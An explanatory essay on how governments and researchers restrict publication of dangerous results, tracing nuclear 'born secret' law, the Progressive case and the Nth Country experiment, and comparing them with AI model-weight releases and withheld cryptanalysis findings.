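# Open Publication and Control of Dangerous AI Research: Lessons from Nuclear Secrecy, Cryptography and NSDD-189

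## What is being decided when a research result could be dangerous?

On December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had told the US government and would not publish their methods.

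Scientists have long had to choose whether to publish a potentially dangerous result, delay it, share it with a few people or keep it secret. Governments have often wanted a say when the result concerns weapons or codes, and the United States has a long public record of trying to settle the matter. Since 1946 American law has treated nuclear knowledge as secret from the moment anyone creates it. From the 1970s to the 1990s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, clashed with academic cryptographers over what they could publish. In 1985 a presidential directive, NSDD-189, made classification the only control on federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

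### The parts of a result

The decision is which parts of a result to release, since its owner can release some without the others. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists what AI researchers can choose to publish: basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. For questions of secrecy, the list should start with one more item, the fact that a result exists.

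That fact has effects of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name an algorithm in December, yet *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had unsettled markets.

A case from earlier in 2026 shows that researchers can publish a result while withholding the method behind it. Elliptic-curve cryptography secures web traffic, encrypted messaging and most cryptocurrencies. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a quantum computer could break it with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the hardware units of such a machine. This is nearly twenty times fewer than earlier estimates. The researchers, from Google and elsewhere, published the number because defenders need it to know how soon they must move to encryption that quantum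 computers cannot break. An attacker can do little with the number alone, and the researchers withheld the quantum circuits, the step-by-step instructions that the machine would run.

Because the method was withheld, outsiders had no ordinary way to check the estimate. Babbush and colleagues therefore issued a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets a stranger confirm a statement without learning the secret behind it. They ran a public simulator program on their private circuits to test whether the circuits computed correctly and stayed within the stated resource limits, and the proof certified that run. In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits described flaws in the program that let the firm forge a proof. The forgery showed that when a method is hidden, trust in the result depends on the check that replaces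 it, though it did not make Google's estimate wrong.

The secret did not last, partly because announcing that the circuits existed drew others to the problem. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), on the specialist site PostQuantum, reports that others had rebuilt and improved the circuits within two months. Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the original paper, had expected this. One reason he gave on his blog applies well beyond quantum computing. He wrote that announcing a solution and refusing to share it is an excellent way to attract attention, and that in a tiny field it could multiply the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold.

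Code carries a different risk because it lowers the skill a user needs. A strong team can often rebuild a program from the paper that describes it, but a weak one cannot. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a ready-made program for attacking a software flaw, which people with very little expertise can run.

The remaining parts are data and model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run and modify it. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews, and then released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that a malicious group could do the same. A University of Washington team had made Grover, a model designed to write fake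 news so that others could study defences against it. The team published code for building the model and dataset, but for some months gave the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who wrote to ask. Anyone who had the data and code and could pay for the computing could train their own weights instead.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain these differences by arguing that each part helps a different group of people. Publication makes the most difference to those who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have found it themselves, a group they call the "Goldilocks zone". A deep insight matters most to capable groups that had narrowly missed finding it, code to less capable ones, and weights to people without the money to train a model. A laboratory that publishes its paper but withholds its weights may therefore stop many amateurs while hardly slowing a well-funded state.

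### Capability results and safety results

AI research has a distinction that the older cases lack, between capability results and safety results. A capability result, such as a cheaper training technique, makes AI systems more capable or shows how to get more capability out of them. A safety result shows how AI systems fail, or how to understand, test or correct them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, bases this distinction on what researchers have to demonstrate. Mainstream AI research has to show what a system can do, while alignment research, the technical core of safety work, has to show what a system cannot be made to do. If a model passes a test 99.9 percent of the time, safety researchers are interested in the 0.1 percent of cases where it fails.

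Many research results can help both regulators and attackers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study, found that language models can bring people with limited bioscience training to expert level or above on some tasks. This finding can warn a regulator of the risk, but it can also encourage a would-be attacker to use the models. The researchers acknowledged this problem and published aggregate results without operational detail. They argued that hiding the finding would obscure a fast-changing risk from the people who have to govern it.

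Defensive tools can also help attackers. When Grover's developers ran its articles through their own detector and kept only those it missed, the remaining articles were harder to detect, which is a reason to be careful with the detector as well as the generator. The December findings on encryption can likewise serve both defense and attack. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models' skill in cryptography to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time, but this safety work also produced a set of attacks.

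### The instruments of control

Governments, funders and researchers have seven main ways to hold a result back.

- Classification is a formal government decision that information is secret, which limits access to people with security clearances. Under the 2009 executive order that the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) describes, it can cover only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls.
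- The born-secret rule makes nuclear information in a defined category secret from the moment anyone creates it, with no decision by an official. The category is Restricted Data. By the Department of Energy's definition of *Restricted Data* it takes in all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have since released.
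- A secrecy order, under the Invention Secrecy Act, forbids an inventor to disclose what a patent application contains. As the patent office explains in USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, the ban covers the invention in any form, so the inventor cannot publish it as a journal article instead.
- Export control is a licensing rule on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. Because of the last clause it can apply to a conversation inside the United States.
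- Prepublication review means showing a manuscript to a reviewer, often a government agency, before publishing it. Some authors do so by choice and others under an obligation.
- Funding conditions are terms in a grant or contract that limit what researchers may publish or who may work on a project. They bind those who take the money.
- Voluntary withholding is a decision by researchers or their employer to keep something back without a legal order. One form with an end built in is coordinated disclosure: the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw, and tells the public later, on an agreed schedule.

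### Six questions for comparing them

These instruments differ in ways their names don't show. Six questions help distinguish them, and the first is whom a rule covers. Classification mostly covers the government's own information and the people cleared to see it. The born-secret rule applies much more widely. The historian of science Peter Galison (2010) points out in *Secrecy in Three Acts* that a scientist in a private laboratory, with no access to secrets and no government money, could go to prison for publishing his own results if he had "reason to believe" that they would injure the United States.

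The controls also differ in what triggers them. Information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it, while the born-secret rule applies automatically because of the subject matter. A secrecy order requires the inventor to file a patent application and a defense agency to object to its disclosure, so it does not apply to a scientist who never seeks a patent, however dangerous the invention.

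The official who issues a restriction is sometimes not the one who decides it is needed. The Commissioner for Patents issues a secrecy order when the head of a defense agency gives notice that disclosure would harm national security, so the agency makes the judgment. When withholding is voluntary, the researcher or company decides, and a company may have commercial reasons for silence or publicity. The government's involvement in voluntary decisions varies, and in December the companies consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

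The burden of proof may matter more than any of these, because the danger of an unpublished result is usually uncertain. The 2009 order on classification requires the official to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information should stay unclassified. Nuclear law has the opposite default. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, officials must determine that Restricted Data can be released "without undue risk" before they release it, so doubt favours secrecy.

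How long a restriction lasts varies just as widely. An official who classifies information sets a date for its release. If no earlier date is possible, the information stays classified for 10 or 25 years, and this period can be extended if the threat persists. A secrecy order lasts one year, but an agency can have it renewed each year. Restricted Data has no expiry date, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing their methods either.

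The last issue is appeal. People with authorized access to classified information can challenge its status, and an interagency panel hears appeals. An inventor can petition against a secrecy order and, if the petition fails, has sixty days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. An outside scientist who thinks a company is withholding too much has little recourse beyond complaining in public.

### What publication gives and secrecy takes

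Publication helps attackers, defenders and other scientists, and secrecy deprives all three of some of that help. Every instrument on the list involves this tradeoff, but the size of each gain and loss varies by field.

For defenders, much depends on whether a fix exists and how quickly it can spread. A programmer can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the fix out over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. It let the holder of one ordinary key work out the key to every door in a building, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a bomb. Encryption falls between the software flaw and the locks. There are replacement standards that the December findings do not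 affect, but replacing a cryptographic system takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI, moving in haste, expected to finish replacing their own systems in the first half of 2027.

How much secrecy hinders attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, especially through independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds a withheld result without access to it. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse. They argue that a researcher should ask what the whole field ought to decide, because otherwise everyone can publish on the ground that someone else would. This argument works well among colleagues who might come to share a norm, but it applies less to a foreign intelligence service. The December statement relied on this point when it noted that American laboratories are not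 the only ones.

The loss to other scientists is the easiest to overlook. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left the general benefits of open science out of their framework and warned readers to weigh them separately. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that broadly suppressing AI capabilities in biology and chemistry could impede medicine, public health and defensive research. Secrecy can also hide how large the danger is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons risk breaking national security laws or treaties, and governments often classify the relevant data. Many researchers therefore test whether AI helps with harmless substitute tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical, and remain very unsure how well the results apply to weapons.

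An obvious compromise is to share dangerous results with only a few people. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes one version for AI systems that do sensitive research, in which trusted institutions would use the systems only through a monitored online service that checks identities and audits every interaction. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured another, in which everyone gets the broad insights but only trusted technical bodies get detailed scenarios. Both arrangements require someone to decide whom to trust, and both depend on the owner of the information coming forward. According to discussion at the workshop, companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know if they aren't protected from legal liability.

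## How does the "born secret" rule for nuclear knowledge work?

Physicists kept nuclear research secret before any law required it. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin showed that neutrons split the uranium nucleus, and by March 1939 experiments indicated that each split releases two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons could split further nuclei, so many physicists realised an extraordinarily powerful bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, and in February 1939 he began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their results on fission.

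Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not join, and the first attempt failed. Quist attributes the failure mainly to "communication difficulties" with Joliot, but also to disagreement among American scientists about the need for secrecy (*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*). Most of the American and British researchers would have accepted a compromise in which authors sent papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay printing them. The editors of the major journals agreed, but nobody put the plan into effect in 1939.

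The American government did not want to censor the research either. When Szilard and others raised the matter with a federal uranium committee, an admiral observing its April 1940 meeting suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Some had already begun withholding papers. Probably the most important of these reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had read the American result.

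Voluntary secrecy did not keep every sensitive paper out of print. The Princeton physicist L. A. Turner withheld a paper on making plutonium, a new element that could also fuel a bomb. Shortly afterwards, a journal printed a paper from Berkeley that dealt with the neighbouring element neptunium and contained a clue to the same idea. This annoyed British scientists enough that their embassy protested.

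At the initiative of Gregory Breit, a physicist and member of the National Academy of Sciences, the National Research Council set up a committee in June 1940 to control the publication of militarily significant research. Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium, which read papers on fission before publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers. The subcommittee promised that journals would eventually print these papers with their original dates, so that authors would keep the credit. This prepublication review was run by scientists and had no legal force.

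The arrangement kept the results secret, but the absence of published papers revealed that there was secret research. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which draws here on the historian David Holloway, a young Soviet physicist named Georgy Flerov had been considered for a Stalin Prize for work on uranium. The referee advised against the award because foreign scientists showed no interest in the subject. Early in 1942 Flerov searched the American and British journals and found nothing on fission. The names of Szilard, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists no longer appeared. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. That October the physicist Igor Kurchatov agreed to head a Soviet bomb project.

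### How information becomes Restricted Data

By then the US Army's Manhattan Project had replaced the physicists' arrangement with strict military secrecy. After the war Congress had to decide how much of it to keep. The first bill, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic science free and allowed controls only on "related technical information". Fermi and other prominent physicists wanted that freedom. But the senators found it hard to separate the two, and early in 1946 they learned that Soviet spies had been spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, also warned them that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on militarily valuable information that private individuals had discovered.

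McMahon's committee then rewrote the bill, changing the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and replacing the two kinds of information with a single secret category, Restricted Data. The bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over running the nuclear programme and deciding what to release. The Department of Energy does that work today.

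The definition of Restricted Data, whose present wording dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, begins with the broad phrase "all data concerning". In a 1980 article reprinted by the House Committee on Government Operations, law professor Mary Cheh argued that the definition could cover evidence that reactors were unsafe, or a study that found more cancer among workers in nuclear plants.

Quist explains that officials can release information from the category but cannot add it, because the information is born there. An official who examines a new document therefore decides whether it already belongs to the category. The rule works this way because a discovery might matter so much to national security that the government could not wait for an official to notice it. Only people with a security clearance may have access to information in the category.

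Information leaves the category only when officials decide to remove it. The 1946 Act allowed this if the information could be published without "adversely affecting the common defense and security". That test was severe because any harm could count against release. The 1954 Act changed the test to "undue risk", which lets officials weigh a small danger against the value of publication. It also required the Commission to review its secrets continuously. For information mainly about the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree to the release, and the president settles disputes.

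The rule's coverage depends on what officials have already released. They can release a whole subject as well as a single document, and later findings in that subject are then unrestricted from the start. In August 1948 the Commission lifted its restrictions on mathematics, instruments and most research in physics and biology. It kept them for weapons, the fission process and the heaviest elements, which still ruled out open work on uranium, plutonium and reactors.

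The rule thus reverses ordinary classification, in which a document is open until an official decides to make it secret. When the responsible office is slow or overworked, an ordinary document stays open but a nuclear one stays secret. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired an atomic energy committee of the New York bar, complained to Congress in 1953 that the Commission could release information only by meeting an "almost impossible burden" of proof. He proposed that most nuclear data outside weapons should be "born free". Congress kept the rule when it rewrote the Act the next year.

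The Department of Energy has since tried to soften the rule. Under its 1998 regulations, officials should not classify nuclear information if there is significant doubt about the need, which is also the default in the ordinary classification system. Quist doubts that the Act gives officials this discretion, since the Act itself classifies the information.

The penalties depend on the state of mind of the person who discloses the information. According to the House committee's account of the law as it stood in 1980, anyone who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could go to prison for life. Anyone who merely had "reason to believe" that the data would be used that way faced up to ten years and a fine of up to $10,000. Government employees and contractors who knowingly passed the data to someone without authorization risked a fine of $2,500,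 whatever their motive. The government could also ask a court for an injunction to prevent a disclosure.

Energy Department officials told the committee, however, that the law did not forbid private citizens merely to possess Restricted Data. They said that whether the government could make independent researchers submit their manuscripts for review was a particularly complex problem. But anyone who invents or discovers something useful for producing nuclear material or atomic energy must either report it to the department or apply for a patent and risk a secrecy order.

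### Does the rule reach private research?

The definition covers "all data" without mentioning who produced them, and the government has long taken this to include private work. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission that Congress seemed to have intended to include private work. He admitted that the text left room for doubt and suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin". The Commission sent his letter to Congress, which took no action.

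For some years the Commission could avoid the question because companies that worked with nuclear secrets got them from the Commission, under contracts that bound them to secrecy. It could also ask for secrecy where it had no contract. In March 1950, Quist writes, it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

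The gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, made the question harder to avoid. By 1960 several American companies wanted to develop centrifuges, which might allow a country to make bomb material cheaply in a small, easily hidden plant. In 1961 the Commission extended its permit rules to this research, even for companies that did not want access to the Commission's secrets. Its staff then drafted a general regulation, Part 26, that would have required a permit to share Restricted Data produced by private research.

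Lawyers inside and outside the government objected to the draft. Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department argued in 1965 that controlling private ideas was a drastic step, and that Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to take it. Franklin Parks, a lawyer for the Commission, replied that Barrett had ignored Congress's main aim in 1946, which was to protect the secret of the bomb. The Justice Department eventually accepted a version without criminal penalties, but the New York City Bar Association called the statutory basis "fragile support" for such a limit on individual rights and thought the regulation unconstitutional. After five years of drafting, the commissioners postponed the regulation in January 1969 and never issued it.

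Another private discovery followed in late 1969, when KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, told the Commission that it was exploring the use of lasers to trigger fusion in pellets of nuclear fuel, a technique that might also help in designing hydrogen bombs. The Commission returned to a 1950s practice of signing contracts that involved no money, which gave it a legal basis for controlling the information. Its reliance on a contract suggests that it did not trust the born-secret rule to bind a company that had signed nothing.

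The Commission continued to assert the broader claim in public. In 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists publication Secrecy News, it issued a notice about isotope separation, which sorts the uranium useful in bombs from the rest. The Commission instructed "any person" working on such techniques, including those with no government money and no access to government secrets, to tell it once a process had worked, so that it could give "appropriate classification and reporting guidance".

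The best-known use of this power against new private research came on June 26, 2001, when the Secretary of Energy determined that some privately produced information about SILEX, a process that uses lasers to enrich uranium, was Restricted Data. Secrecy News at first called this the only time the government had used the power, but published a correction after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Energy Department's classification office, recalled at least one other case, involving a different kind of laser separation. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the office, remembered that the government had considered some of KMS's fusion technology classified in the early 1970s. Both accounts are from memory, but KMS's dealings with the Commission fit Siebert's.

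According to Quist, SILEX was the first case under the 1998 regulations, which require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally, and in writing, that private information is Restricted Data. The department has thus brought back, for private research, the official decision that the born-secret rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979, the government took its claim to court against an unwilling private party, *The Progressive*, a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. The magazine had asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, to write about government secrecy. Morland spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials and scientists, and visiting weapons plants and museums. From this he worked out how a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set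 off a much larger fusion one. The government never argued that he had seen classified documents.

Sam Day, the magazine's managing editor, believed that the mystique of the hydrogen bomb kept ordinary people out of the debate on the arms race. He thought an article explaining the bomb would show how little the secrecy was worth. In February 1979 he sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, who later advised the defence and wrote a book on the case, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). They recall finding serious errors in the draft, as well as ideas that were new to them but that a competent physicist could have worked out. The draft gave none of the sizes or precise shapes that a designer would need, and they thought a country starting from it would still have to spend billions of dollars. One of the four, George Stanford, still feared that taking the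 mystique out of the bomb might prompt some government to begin research it would not otherwise have started.

Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the editors not to print the article. When they refused, he gave his copy to the Energy Department. The editors then sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and that the magazine could publish if it cut or rewrote them, but the editors refused. On March 9, the court issued a temporary restraining order, which it wanted to keep as short as possible (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*).

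The order was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, and American courts presume such bans to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote then that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

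Government lawyers argued that the hydrogen bomb case differed from the Pentagon Papers case in two ways. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed a court to stop a violation, whereas Congress had never authorized the 1971 injunction. Morland's article also contained technical information that another country could use, while the Pentagon Papers were history. Morland had worked from open sources, but the lawyers said that a core of the article had never appeared in print, and that even public facts could become secret again when "drawn together, synthesized and collated" into something dangerous.

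The magazine replied that anyone willing to look could find the information. It cited a wartime appeals court case about a man who compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, trade catalogues and other lawful sources. It also argued that the Act was too broad and too vague. The Act banned communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data but did not mention publishing, and a citizen had no way to know which facts the government had released.

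The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) reported that Judge Robert Warren was disappointed that the two sides had not settled, because the case might set "a dangerous precedent". On March 26 he granted the government a preliminary injunction, which barred publication while the case went on.

Warren thought that a medium-sized country might use Morland's article to avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider the article a recipe. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He found concepts in it that he could not find in public sources, and he credited Morland with the skill to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The Supreme Court had suggested in a 1931 case that a government could stop a newspaper from printing troop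 movements in wartime, and Warren decided that the design of a hydrogen bomb was the modern equivalent.

The weak point in Warren's reasoning is that an article that "could possibly" help some country move faster does not obviously threaten direct and immediate damage, which was the test he said it met. To bridge this gap, he argued that a mistake could kill an enormous number of people. Cheh objected that making a harmful act easier is not the same as causing it. She argued that if courts could ban whatever made harm easier, the ban might extend to the formulas for napalm and nerve gas.

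### How the case ended without a ruling

The magazine appealed, but others made the injunction pointless before the appeals court ruled. On August 27 Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter on bomb design that disclosed substantially the same information. The Energy Department declared the letter classified. On September 15 the government obtained an order against a student paper in Berkeley that was about to print it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection* published the letter. Officials had not known that the newspaper had a copy.

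The government dropped the case on September 17. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine published Morland's article in November (Parker, 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*). The injunction had delayed the article by about half a year.

The lawsuit had also damaged the secrecy it was meant to protect. Government weapons experts were supposed to neither confirm nor deny what outsiders wrote about bomb design. But to win the injunction, the government released a sworn statement by the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, that Morland had correctly described the general principles of a thermonuclear weapon. Until then, foreign readers could only guess whether a writer with so little scientific training had got it right.

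Under a settlement in September 1980, the government released about 95 percent of the secret court papers and promised not to prosecute anyone under the Act over the affair. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record. Parker regards Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, but the House committee thought its value as precedent was unclear because the case ended before he made a final decision and no higher court reviewed it. Warren had found only that the statute was neither vague nor too broad, and had not expressly ruled on whether information can be born secret.

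A criminal trial might have tested the rule, but the settlement prevented one. Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman who followed the case closely, doubted that prosecutors could have won. They would have had to convince twelve jurors that a private citizen meant to injure the United States or had reason to believe that his article would be used to do so. At a hearing in March 1980, McCloskey asked whether the threat of the law was a more useful weapon than the law itself. Eric Fygi, a lawyer for the Energy Department, answered that this "may very well be true". The department still maintained that the Act had worked, since two judges had enforced it, and that the born-secret rule remained vital to national security.

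Even a future case might not settle the constitutional question. Cheh pointed out that the Supreme Court does not read a law as permitting something that may be unconstitutional unless Congress has explicitly said so. A court could therefore decide that the Act does not cover private research, without deciding whether Congress has the power to make a citizen's own ideas secret.

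## Did nuclear secrecy work, and what did it cost science?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The bomb spread much more slowly. By the mid-1990s, only six countries had set off nuclear explosions and three others had gained the ability to do so, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*. Secrecy may have helped, but countries that wanted a bomb also had to find uranium, build reactors and train engineers, so the slow spread does not show how much of the delay secrecy caused.

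### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts began to worry about an "Nth country", meaning whichever came next. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, tried to isolate the role of knowledge in developing a bomb. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the laboratory wanted to see whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified information.

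David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began work half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could read anything in the open literature. When they needed an experiment or a large calculation, they wrote to a committee of laboratory staff, who replied in writing as the imaginary country's technicians. Everything had to be in writing because a weapons designer's raised eyebrow could have given the physicists a hint, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

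Of the two American designs from 1945, the physicists chose implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it sustains a chain reaction. They passed over the simpler design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, partly because they found implosion a more interesting problem. Two Livermore colleagues who reviewed the work remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

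Even so, the design took only three person-years. The group submitted it in December 1966, and the laboratory gave it a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson later recalled hearing that the bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. The design was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

The experiment covered only design. The rules let the physicists assume that they could have any material in any shape, so they never had to obtain plutonium or machine it. Livermore estimated that the plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, placed the three physicists in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three could have succeeded.

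Working inside a weapons laboratory gave them access to its computers and to written answers from its experts, and they noted several possible leaks from colleagues. But they could not debate their ideas with those experts, which Frank considered a real handicap. Perhaps their greatest advantage was knowing from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project physicists had not known but which had been public knowledge since Hiroshima.

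Although the physicists used only public sources, their design was classified from the moment they created it, so the laboratory gave them security clearances at the outset. Energy Department reviewers have since blacked out the list of publications the physicists consulted, presumably because a good reading list would save a bomb-maker time. The National Security Archive finds this caution about design information hard to fault, but says the main barrier to new nuclear powers is still access to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction.

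### What a blueprint leaves out

MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that much of the knowledge needed to turn a good design into a bomb is never written down. They call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully put into words, such as the ability to ride a bicycle, and that they mostly learn by practicing alongside someone who already has it. This does not really support secrecy, because a skill that nobody can write down is hard to acquire whether or not a government classifies the documents.

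The Manhattan Project is part of their evidence. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. By 1943 the physicists understood most of the nuclear physics, but they had underestimated the engineering, such as working with plutonium and casting explosives precisely.

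MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories. Designers said that even the best computer programs left out important physics, and that they were pleased when a bomb's explosive energy came within 25 percent of the prediction. One had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and found he could not. A newcomer with the right training needed about five years to become useful. Some interviewees had a motive to stress their own judgment, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests, but colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that judgment mattered.

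Countries that tried to copy an American bomb provide stronger evidence. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, received them in the second half of 1945 and decided to build a copy. The work took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Khariton said his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

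Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. It too set out to copy the American bomb, but the work took five years and produced a somewhat different design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

The argument has weaknesses, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several. These countries were also making their own fissile material, so nobody can say how long the weapon design alone would have taken. The first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the craft is so hard to learn. A country can also buy machines that do some of what skilled workers once did, and a crude bomb might need less skill than a modern one. Iraq, however, bought a great deal of equipment abroad and still had no bomb by 1991, although its programme seems to have begun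 in the mid-1970s. MacKenzie and Spinardi largely blame a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid on a reactor in 1981 had also set the programme back.

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), makes a more modest claim that fits both Livermore's result and the history of copying. A country without the tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but this is unlikely to stop its programme. The delay gives other governments time to respond.

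### Germany, the Soviet Union and the smaller countries

Secrecy may have had its greatest success before the law existed, when American physicists withheld the graphite measurement that German scientists got wrong. But withholding it mattered only because the Germans made that mistake, which nobody in America could have counted on. Dennis's history also makes it doubtful that the correct figure would have led to a German bomb. By late 1941 the German authorities had decided not to attempt anything on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and the Americans were wrong to believe they were in a race. A working graphite reactor might have changed the German decision, but this is speculation.

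Secrecy failed to keep the most important secret, the design of the plutonium bomb, from the Soviet Union. Khariton had Fuchs's documents months before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, so the Act came too late to protect the design. It did end cooperation with Britain, which had helped to create the bomb. The American government also deliberately released some useful facts in 1945 in the Smyth Report, its official history of the project, which revealed that both uranium and plutonium would work. MacKenzie and Spinardi think this helped the Soviet team, which could concentrate on plutonium first without fear of wasting years on a material that wouldn't work.

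Smaller countries worked out some of the secrets for themselves. Norway and the Netherlands started a joint research reactor in July 1951, when most American reactor designs were still secret. In 1953 Dutch physicists enriched a few milligrams of uranium with a machine of their own, after the American inventor of the technique declined to share details.

American, British and Canadian officials had expected something like this. At a 1948 declassification conference, they agreed that a competent enemy could eventually discover any scientific fact independently. After that, they thought, secrecy would only hold back the country that practised it and its friends. In 1950 they agreed to release the designs of low-power research reactors, partly because France already had one and Norway was building one.

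### What secrecy cost

Research on controlled fusion shows how secrecy can lead several countries to duplicate each other's work. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as in a hydrogen bomb, and scientists hoped to make this happen slowly enough to run a power station. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union pursued the idea separately and in secret until 1958, and their programmes met the same obstacles. They presented their work that year at the Atoms for Peace conference in Geneva.

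A physicist who had worked at Los Alamos recalled in the review Inference that even sitting in on a fusion seminar there required a security clearance. According to the same account, the 1958 Geneva conference showed that "the Russians had more to teach us than we them". If so, American secrecy had protected little, and Soviet secrecy had kept useful knowledge from the Americans. Nobody can say how many years an earlier exchange would have saved, and fusion remained difficult even after the research was opened up.

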